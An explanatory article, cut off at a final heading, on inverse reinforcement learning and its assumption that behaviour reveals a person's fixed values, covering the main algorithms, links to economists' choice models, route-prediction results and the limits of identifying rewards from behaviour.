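# Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that behaviour reveals a person's true values

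## What does inverse reinforcement learning do, and what does it assume about people?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent (a person, an animal or another machine) wants from what it does. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for the things the agent wants more. Economists have long done something similar, called revealed preference. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, current work on eliciting preferences typically deals with single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of decisions.

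Inverse reinforcement learning began as a way to model behaviour and to train machines by example. Researchers later proposed using it to teach machines human values. This use assumes that each person has a fixed reward function and that their behaviour expresses it.

### States, actions and rewards

IRL usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward function R assigns a number to each state, to each action in a state, or to each move from one state to the next, depending on the convention. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the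 weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

A policy is a rule saying what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. To compare single actions, researchers use a quantity called Q. It adds the reward for taking action a in state s to the discounted value of what follows, on the supposition that the agent acts optimally from then on:

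Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the transition probability, and V(s′) is the best value the agent can get from s′ onwards. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q.

Suppose a person can either get up to brew coffee or stay put. Getting up takes effort and has a reward of −1. The coffee machine works four times out of five, and the coffee, if it comes, arrives one step later and has a reward of 5. Staying put has a reward of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q of brewing is −1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.6, so the optimal policy is to brew. For someone who cares far less about even the near future and has a discount factor of 0.2, the Q of brewing is −1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 = −0.2, so the optimal policy is to stay put, although both people value coffee equally.

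Reinforcement learning derives behaviour from rewards. A designer supplies the reward function, and the learner tries things out and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. In chess the rewards are easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that programs that learned from these rewards by playing against themselves surpassed the best human players.

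IRL infers rewards from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as starting with an MDP whose reward function is missing and finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, which are records of the states the agent passed through and what it did in each. In the kitchen, an observer who sees the person get up, and who knows both the discount factor of 0.9 and the quality of the machine, can work out that coffee must be worth at least about 1.4 times the effort of making it. An observer who wrongly put the discount factor at 0.2 would conclude from the same morning that coffee is worth at least 6.25 times the effort. The behaviour is consistent with both conclusions, which differ because the observers assumed different discount factors for the person.

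### Why the inverse problem looked worth solving

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. A bee's reward function, for example, has to be inferred from watching it forage. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They defined it as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They proposed using it for apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert, and for finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising.

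Inverse reinforcement learning is useful for apprenticeship because, outside games, it is often unclear what the reward function should be. Rawat and Rust borrow the examples of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Arora and Doshi work through a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, then find that it also has to leave a safe gap behind one car and not cut in too close ahead of another. Each addition needs tuning against the rest. The designer could instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from existing recordings of human drivers.

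Researchers also train systems to copy what the drivers do in each state, an approach called imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Russell argued that learning the reward function transfers better, because a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the goals behind it still apply. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment with a four-legged robot "ant". When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, a policy from an imitation method failed completely. With a method built to recover a portable reward function, the ant could use that reward to learn a new crawling gait.

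### From robots to human values

The case for using IRL on human values starts from an old worry about giving machines the wrong objective. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who hands a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt must make certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this line and adds a textbook example. A designer rewards a vacuum-cleaning robot for each bit of dirt it cleans up, and the optimal policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, for ever. People misstate their objectives even in simple tasks, and human values are so broad and hard to put into words that listing them by hand seems hopeless.

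Value learning means having a machine learn what people value instead of programming those values in. *Value Learning*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much early discussion of AI safety, traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's learner would consider many possible sets of values and weigh each by its likelihood. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) offers a way to estimate those likelihoods. The machine watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it.

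Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this simple plan had two flaws. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of serving the human's reward easily fixes this. The second flaw is that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. Their remedy was to treat the problem as a cooperative game between human and robot. This changes how the human behaves in front of the robot, but the robot is still trying to learn a reward function that the human has.

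Researchers still advocate this approach. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents inferring rewards from demonstrations, preferences and choices as a practical and principled way to align language models after their initial training on text. It acknowledges that human behaviour "may be suboptimal, inconsistent, or poorly articulated", but still treats it as one of the most informative sources available.

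### Copying someone and learning what they value

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function. In imitation learning, the aim is to reproduce an expert's performance, so the inferred reward need not match what the expert really cared about as long as it helps. In preference elicitation, the aim is to understand what someone wants, so the inferred reward has to be correct. Ramachandran and Amir made the same distinction in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), between apprenticeship and cases where knowing the rewards is "a goal by itself".

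A learner can behave well even if it infers the wrong reward function, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation. For a driver, these might be speed, distance to the next car and time spent in the wrong lane. The value of a policy is then the sum, with the same weights, of its feature counts, which measure how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average after discounting. If the learner's feature counts match the expert's, both policies have the same value under every possible set of weights. The learner therefore does about as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, even if it never finds out what they are.

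Much of what IRL has achieved is of this kind. Researchers recorded an expert operator flying a remote-controlled helicopter, inferred preferences over 24 features of flight, and used the result to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. Because the helicopter flew successfully, it didn't matter whether the inferred weights matched what the pilot cared about. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of is an intermediate case. Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The system needs to capture how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills and scenery, but it uses this only for the same sort of decision that it learned from.

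Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices usually want to do more than reproduce past behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car ownership in Denmark, which has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The tax had varied so little that economists could not tell directly from past behaviour what a cut would do. They instead estimated what car buyers wanted, simulated other tax rates, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off. That conclusion is justified only if the estimated preferences are the ones people have. A reward function that merely reproduced the sales figures under the old tax would not support it.

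A machine that is supposed to act on human values is in the same position as the Danish study, but more vulnerable to error. It will face choices that no human demonstrated, possibly with abilities that no human has, and it will use the inferred reward to decide what counts as an improvement. The assumption about people therefore matters a lot for value learning, even though a machine that only imitates people can often do well when the assumption is wrong.

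### What the premise contains

The formal set-up in the 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate makes the assumption easy to take apart. There is a true reward function, R*. Some process g turns it into the person's policy, so that an observer sees π = g(R*). The algorithm has its own behavioural model f, the assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy (some authors call it a planner). The algorithm then settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = π. For R′ to be what the person values, several things have to hold:

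- **The person has a reward function.** R* has to be there before anyone infers it.
- **It stays fixed.** One R* has to lie behind all the observations, and it must still be the person's when the machine acts on it.
- **Behaviour expresses it by a known rule.** The model f has to match the real process g. Where the two differ, the model is misspecified.
- **The rule runs backwards.** If several quite different reward functions lead to the same policy under f, even unlimited observation cannot tell them apart. This is the question of identifiability.

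These assumptions can fail separately. A person might have stable values but act on them in ways that no programmer has modelled. Even if someone acts perfectly on their values, an observer might find several different sets of values that explain the same behaviour.

Value learning also assumes that one of the reward functions that fit a person's behaviour is correct, and that a fact about the person makes it correct. This fact is a ground truth of values. It exists before the inference and determines whether the inference is right. Fitting the behaviour is too weak a test, because some reward function always fits. Ng and Russell noticed in their early work on inverse reinforcement learning that a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with whatever anyone does.

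### Must behaviour be perfect?

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a LessWrong post from February 2024, argues that value learning turns alignment into a problem of knowledge. On this view, a correct set of values exists in the form of a human reward function, and the task is to discover it and get a machine to learn it. The post's author doubts that any such fixed target exists, since the values people draw on shift with the situation. The post also attributes to IRL a simplistic view of ground truth, in which the behaviour the machine observes always displays the person's values perfectly.

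A commenter on the post objected to the word "perfectly", pointing out that IRL typically includes a model of how people make errors. The best-known such model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better actions and rarely make serious mistakes. The commenter still considered the error model simplistic, only "on a higher level".

The 2000 formulation of inverse reinforcement learning assumed that behaviour perfectly expresses a person's values, as it relied on "observed, optimal behavior". By 2007, Ramachandran and Amir had modelled an expert who chooses good actions more often than bad ones but not always, and another group published a related model in 2008. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such experts "noisily expert" and class both models as variations on the original assumption of expert demonstration.

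But the correction changes only the assumed link between values and behaviour. It still assumes that the person has true values and, if anything, relies on them more, because an action can only be a mistake relative to some standard. A footnote in the post anticipates this point, noting that an IRL agent may treat its current estimate as imperfect while still assuming that a perfect one exists. Likewise, in the 2016 cooperative game, the human observes a "static" reward parameter at the start and the robot does not, so the robot is uncertain only about that parameter's value.

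*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the point to assistance games, which grew out of that cooperative game. In these designs, a machine defers to people because it is unsure what they want. The paper argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. The machine can assign a probability to every candidate reward function, but it cannot represent the possibility that none of them is right.

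## How does an algorithm get from behaviour to a reward function?

Every evening a person walks home past a doughnut shop and then a vegetarian café. On eight evenings in ten they stop for doughnuts, and on the other two they eat at the café. To infer from this record how much the person values doughnuts and the café, an algorithm needs a behavioural model. The main methods of inverse reinforcement learning differ mostly in which model they use.

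### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the strictest model, in which the person always takes the best action. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. An action is then optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, derives this condition for the observed action a₁ and every alternative a:

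Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) is the reward in state s plus the discounted value of whatever follows under the observed policy. An observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can therefore write every V as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each condition then becomes a linear inequality in the rewards, so a computer can use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to search for rewards that satisfy them all.

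These conditions are too easy to satisfy, because any constant reward meets them, not only the all-zero one, as Martin notes in university lecture slides. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that chooses the reward function under which the observed actions are better than the second-best actions by the widest margin. Nothing in the behaviour itself supports this rule. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir later showed that it amounts to a prior belief that most states carry no reward.

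This method fails on the doughnut example. If the ten evenings are alike and the person always acts optimally, stopping and walking on must have exactly the same value, because the person does both. An observer would have to conclude that someone who chooses doughnuts four times as often as the café doesn't care which they get. No reward function gives the observed behaviour any margin over the alternatives. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) criticise a later margin method for the same reason. It struggles whenever no single reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else, which happens often when people are imperfect.

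### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng relaxed the assumption that the expert behaves optimally, describing the expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward. They still assumed that the reward exists and is a weighted sum of known features. In a footnote, they suggest that a driver's true reward function is perhaps "personal happiness", and that the practical difficulty is writing it down as a function of the states.

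Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature counts. It then finds the weights under which the expert beats that policy by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a collection with the first. In the next round, it looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that it always stops, and that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. A designer can then pick a policy from the collection or mix several to come close to the expert's feature counts.

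In the doughnut example, with one feature for each place to eat, the algorithm might begin with a policy of always going to the café. The person eats doughnuts more often than this policy would, so the first weights favour doughnuts, and the best policy for those weights is to stop for doughnuts every evening. The algorithm then ends, because no weights make the person's record better than both policies. Choosing between the two policies at random, with four-to-one odds in favour of doughnuts, reproduces the record perfectly. But the final weights do not rank doughnuts above the café.

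### Allowing for slips

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, infers a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The observer starts with a prior, the plausibility of each reward function before seeing any evidence. The observer then multiplies each function's prior probability by the probability of the recorded actions if that function were the true one. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior distribution. There are too many possible reward functions to list, so the algorithm draws samples from the posterior.

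The premise enters when the observer works out how probable the actions are. That calculation needs a rule for how often a person with given values would take each action, and the usual rule is Boltzmann rationality:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value Q, and the sign ∝ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to one. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit always does, as Ng and Russell's method assumes.

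For two options the formula reduces to a statement about odds. The odds of choosing one option over the other are exp(β × the difference in value), so the logarithm of the odds is β times the difference. The person chooses doughnuts over the café at odds of 4 to 1. If each evening is a single Boltzmann choice, then

β × (value of doughnuts − value of café) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The record determines only the product of β and the difference in value between the two meals. If value is measured in pounds and β = 1, the person would give up about £1.39 to have doughnuts instead of the café meal. With β = 5 the figure is 28 pence, and with β = 0.1 it is nearly £14. A careful chooser with a faint preference and an erratic chooser with a strong one can therefore produce the same ten evenings. More data of the same kind would give a more exact estimate of the odds but would not distinguish these two people.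 A price change could help, if the observer is willing to assume that a pound off the price is worth exactly a pound to the person. If doughnuts went up by £1 and the person then chose evenly, the original preference must have been worth £1, and β must be 1.39.

Researchers often fix β. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets the scale of the randomness to 1 and absorbs it into the reward. This is convenient and does not harm predictions of choices, but the inferred values are then in units of the person's own randomness. Comparing the strength of two people's preferences therefore requires the further assumption that their choices are equally random.

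For any positive β, the observer infers that the person values doughnuts more, because under this model the more frequent choice always has the higher value. The model also makes large mistakes rare. If the difference in value between the two meals were five times as large, the person would choose the worse one about once in a thousand evenings. An observer who thinks that this person really prefers the café and gives in to the smell of doughnuts needs a different model of behaviour that allows for systematic mistakes.

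### The least committed explanation

Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a similar formula, but started from Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner's feature counts match the expert's. They noticed that very different patterns of behaviour can meet this requirement. Their companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match these totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses all 12 bridges.

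They ruled out such oddities with the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the possibilities, and the principle is to choose the most even distribution that satisfies the known constraints. This gives each route a probability proportional to exp(total reward of the route), where the reward is a weighted sum of the route's features. Routes with equal rewards are therefore equally likely, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

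An algorithm finds the weights by trial and correction. It works backwards from the destination to compute how attractive each road is under the current weights, then forwards from the starting point to compute how often a driver following the model would use each road. If the modelled drivers use interstates more than the real drivers did, the algorithm lowers the reward for interstate driving, and if they use them less, it raises it. When the modelled and real totals match, the weights are those that make the recorded trips most probable.

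The maximum entropy formula resembles the one in Bayesian IRL but applies to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Under the maximum entropy model, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action-by-action model, the driver first chooses between two roads of equal value, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. These probabilities can change on the return trip. An observer using the action-by-action model would therefore infer a preference from equal use of the three routes, while an observer using the maximum entropy model would not.

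The 2008 method has its own bias when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a person might choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for 2 or nothing. Both are worth 1 on average, but the method weights each action by the average exponentiated reward of its possible outcomes. That is 4.19 for the gamble (the average of e² and e⁰) and 2.72 for the certain reward (e¹), so the model predicts that people will gamble about 61 percent of the time. If someone chose each option equally often, the method would infer that they dislike the gamble. Rawat and Rust trace this bias to the method's measure of entropy, which includes randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices.

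Ziebart and others removed it in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness of the choices. The solution is the Boltzmann formula again, but with a "soft" Q in place of the ordinary one. Ordinary Q supposes that the person will act optimally from the next step on. Soft Q supposes that they will go on choosing in the same variable way, and replaces the best value available in each state with

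V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. This soft value is always a little higher than the best single option, and it rises with the number of good options. For this reason the shared stretch of road in the three-route example attracts two thirds of the drivers, since two good routes lie beyond it.

The entropy derivation involves no concept of values or mistakes. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce the matching of feature counts, and they would work equally well for the movements of a falling leaf. The premise that behaviour reveals values enters afterwards, when someone interprets the weights as what the driver cares about.

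### The economists' version

Economists had been using the same formula for two decades. Dynamic discrete choice, a family of models that estimates preferences from sequences of decisions, dates back to 1987, when John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices. Rust also co-wrote the 2026 survey that compares the fields, in which he and Rawat conclude that maximum causal entropy IRL and the standard version of dynamic discrete choice are nearly the same model.

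In the economists' version, the person always takes the option with the highest total value. That total is Q, which the observer can model, plus a term that only the person knows. The extra term might reflect being tired that evening, having had doughnuts at work, or wanting to meet a friend at the café. To an observer who cannot see these terms, the choices look random. If the terms follow a bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and are independent across options and from one evening to the next, the choice probabilities exactly match the Boltzmann formula with a soft Q. The parameter β is then one divided by the spread of the hidden terms. Economists adopt these conditions largely because they make the computation manageable, but the conditions are strong. A week-long craving for sugar, for example, would violate the independence between evenings.

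The same formula has at least three interpretations. In dynamic discrete choice, the apparent randomness comes from influences the observer cannot see. In maximum causal entropy IRL, it reflects a taste for mixed strategies, as if the person received a bonus for varying their behaviour. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about this. Bayesian IRL treats the randomness as error. It uses the ordinary Q, so its formula differs slightly over sequences of decisions, but all three approaches give identical probabilities for a single choice such as the doughnuts.

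The readings have different implications for whether a machine would help the person by taking over and bringing doughnuts every evening. With β set to 1 and the café valued at 0, doughnuts are worth 1.39. If the café evenings were slips, the person has been getting 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 on average, and the machine raises this to 1.39. If the person had good reasons on those evenings, they have been getting the soft value, ln(4 + 1) = 1.61, because each evening they took whichever option suited them. The machine then lowers this to 1.39. A taste for variety also gives 1.61 when its bonus is included. No number of further evenings would show whether the machine was helping, because the readings agree about everything the observer can see.

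The formula doesn't determine which choices were mistakes, and a machine that is supposed to help people with their mistakes has to identify them. This matters less to the economists, who already treat the choices as correct.

Both fields also tend to assume that the person's beliefs about the world are accurate, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Under any of these models, someone who has never noticed the café would look like someone who dislikes it.

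### What the methods achieve on real roads

Route choice suits these methods well because the map supplies the states and actions, each turn has a predictable result, and GPS records what drivers do. Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of driving from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They described routes by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the remaining 7,403.

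Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent. The model's route matched at least 90 percent of the real one on 53 percent of trips, against 43 percent for the fastest route. The 78.8 percent figure is an average overlap, although Rawat and Rust describe the result as correctly predicting nearly 80 percent of paths. The action-by-action model from Bayesian IRL came close, with an overlap of 77.3 percent.

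With the time of day and live traffic reports added, the version in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reached an overlap of 82.6 percent. When it knew the destination, it also predicted 93.2 percent of turns at intersections, compared with 86.2 percent for the best method based on counting drivers' past choices in similar circumstances. The gains come from modelling reasons for actions, because a penalty for congestion also applies to streets where the researchers had never recorded a driver.

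All these numbers measure prediction, however. Ziebart and colleagues wanted to recommend routes, but tested predictions instead because, they wrote, the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess. They also pooled the 25 drivers and fitted one set of weights, so the resulting reward function may not belong to any of them. Their own survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city gives a reason for caution about pooling. For one familiar journey, no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any of six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with the conditions. The paper attributes the leftover randomness in one place to drivers who "imperfectly minimize" their costs, and in another to influences that the model does not observe.

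The Google Maps system applies the same ideas on a far larger scale. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) gave each link in the road network its own reward parameter. They measured route quality by how often the suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route after engineers had added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent of trips, a relative gain of 16 percent. The relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24 percent, measured in a smaller set of cities because the team had no worldwide data for them.

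A gain of nearly seven percentage points over a tuned commercial baseline is impressive, but nobody asked the travellers whether they preferred the new routes. The recorded trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode. Some of them were probably following a route Google had already suggested, so matching their behaviour may partly mean matching earlier advice.

The experiments also compared behavioural models on the same roads. In the test cities, using the richest reward function for each, a method that assumes people optimise perfectly matched 46.8 percent of car trips. Bayesian IRL matched 49.9 percent and maximum entropy 50.1 percent. The team's own hybrid, which supposes that people weigh up many routes for the next few steps and assume they will take the best one after that, matched 50.3 percent. Allowing for randomness clearly helped, but the kind of randomness hardly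 mattered, so accurate route prediction is poor evidence that any one of these models describes how people turn their values into choices.

A reward parameter can improve predictions without representing anybody's values. In one case, a map wrongly listed a road in Nottingham as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed, and the routing system kept sending people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers went through the gate instead, and the algorithm learned a large positive reward for that stretch of road, which cancelled the map error and produced the right route. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their system will inadvertently learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. They attribute this to noisy and suboptimal trips that survived their filters, but in Nottingham the drivers had behaved sensibly and the mistake was in the map.

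## If people always acted on their values, would their behaviour reveal them?

Suppose a person has one fixed reward function and always acts on it by a rule that the observer knows. The observer also knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and can watch indefinitely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the observer can then learn the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state. Inferring the reward function from the policy is harder, because many reward functions lead to the same policy.

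### Rewards that only restate the behaviour

A reward of zero for everything still fits anyone who always takes the best action, and watching more people does not rule it out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator as a constraint on the reward function. Extra demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidates, and a constant reward always stays in that set because it satisfies every constraint. Another reward function that always fits gives 1 point for whatever the person does in each state and nothing for any other action, as if the person wanted only to do what they already do.

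The zero reward no longer fits if the person follows the Boltzmann formula, because it predicts that they will choose all their options equally often. The doughnut record, with its split of eight evenings to two, rules that out. But another reward function fits any such policy exactly:

r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

We can check this by setting β to 1 and assuming that the soft value of every state is zero. Future states then add nothing to Q(s, a), so it equals the reward, ln π(a | s). The soft value is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. Here exp(Q) is π(a | s), so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which matches the assumption. The Boltzmann formula then gives back π(a | s).

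On the doughnut record, r̂ is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for doughnuts and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the café. The difference is 1.39, the same as the Boltzmann estimate from these evenings. For a single choice with no later consequences, the log-policy reward is therefore as good as any other. But the construction works for every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one generated by rolling dice, so a perfect fit is no evidence that any values produced the behaviour.

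The log-policy reward becomes a problem when actions have later consequences. A person might stop at the doughnut shop because they like doughnuts, or because a friend usually turns up there later. Either way, the log-policy reward assigns the whole attraction to the act of stopping. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this reward equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is, counting its future effects, than the person's overall prospects in that state. They call such a reward "entangled" with the environment that produced it.

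### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a general way to move reward between the present and the future without changing the best policy. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change, called potential shaping, adds γΦ to the person's reward when they enter a state and subtracts Φ when they leave it. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to γΦ and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the person does.

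A person leaving the office can either follow a road straight home or take a path through a park, which adds a step. They care only about getting home, which is worth 10, and their discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the park has a potential of 10, and the office and home each have a potential of 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office to home | 10 | 10 | −0.31 |
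| Office to park | 0 | 9 | −1.31 |
| Park to home | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The road is worth 10 under both reward functions. The path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the true reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the shaped reward. With β at 1, the person therefore takes the road on 73 percent of evenings under either one. Yet the shaped reward describes someone who values walking into the park and places no value on going home from there.

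The log-policy reward is also a shaped reward, obtained by setting each state's potential equal to its soft value. It includes no positive reward for getting home, but the road still scores 1 more than the path.

Cao and colleagues prove that this freedom is as large as it could be. For a person who follows the soft version of the Boltzmann formula, an observer can assign any value v(s) they like to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

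R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward. The policy can't determine the rewards uniquely because there are more unknown rewards than independent numbers in the policy. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, but the policy has only 400 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one free number per state, however long the observer watches.

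### What the behaviour does settle

When an action's outcome depends on chance, different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour. Suppose again that a coffee machine works four times out of five, and that a person gets 5 if coffee comes and 0 if it doesn't. Pressing the button is worth 4 on average. Someone who gets nothing from coffee and 20 from watching the machine fail also averages 4, and would press the button just as often. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "redistribution over next states" for any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that doesn't change their average.

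They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. They also prove that a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Together, these results mean that any reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true reward function, as long as the environment stays the same. If a machine took over the walk home using the shaped reward from the table, it would choose the road, and the person would be no worse off.

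If people always acted on their values, those values would be harder to infer. Their behaviour would show which actions are best by their values but, outside trivial cases, not how the other policies rank. For example, if someone has doughnuts every evening, an observer cannot tell whether the café is a close second or whether they would rather go hungry than eat there. Occasional evenings at the café would let the observer measure how strongly the person prefers doughnuts, provided the observer knew how slips depend on value.

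### When the environment changes

A machine that learns human values in one environment will have to act on them in others. Suppose the council locks the park, so the path now leads back to the office. A machine that stored the shaped reward as a number for each action still gets 9 points every time it takes the path. Taking it for ever is worth 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90, while going home is worth 10, so the machine's best policy is to keep walking to the locked gate. The log-policy reward fails in a different case, when the road and the path swap destinations. It still favours the road, which is now the slow way home.

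Even a tiny change in the environment can be enough. A reward of −996 for coffee and 4,004 for a failed machine also averages 4 when the machine works 80 percent of the time. If a repair raises that to 81 percent, the average drops to −46, while the true value of pressing the button rises slightly to 4.05. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for all the standard behavioural models. Whenever the transition probabilities differ, even in one state, some pairs of reward functions that fit the original behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new environment, ranking its policies in almost exactly opposite orders.

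The same goes for the discount factor, except where actions don't affect what happens next. If the park has a potential of −100, entering it gives a reward of −90 and going home from there gives 110. At the person's own discount factor of 0.9, the path is still worth −90 + 99 = 9. A machine with a slightly higher discount factor of 0.95 would value it at 14.5 and walk through the park every day.

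These are worst cases. An algorithm designed to favour small or simple rewards would never assign 4,004 points to a broken coffee machine. But favouring such rewards adds an assumption about the person that their behaviour cannot confirm.

Fu and colleagues tested a method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's moves from a learner's, trains the learner to fool it, and then reads the reward off the classifier. They gave the classifier a separate term to absorb any shaping and let the reward itself depend only on the state. In small random worlds with 16 states, this version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward, which led to behaviour only slightly better than random when the researchers changed the transition probabilities. In a maze, agents with action-dependent rewards headed for the old route even after a wall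 had been moved to block it.

The simulated ant with two disabled legs was the hardest of these tests. An ant trained on the true reward after the injury scored 315.5, one trained on the inferred state-only reward scored 130.3, and a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8. The inferred reward had clearly captured something about going forwards, but training on it gave well under half the score of training on the true reward. The result may also be hard to reproduce. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a successful transfer to the disabled ant with a different method, but its rerun of the 2017 method did not match the published performance.

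Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward carries over to any transition probabilities if the states are sufficiently connected and the true reward also depends only on the state. The second condition holds for an ant that the experimenters rewarded for moving forwards. It is doubtful for people, who care about what they do as well as where they end up. For example, the effort of getting up counts against making coffee.

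### Watching in more than one environment

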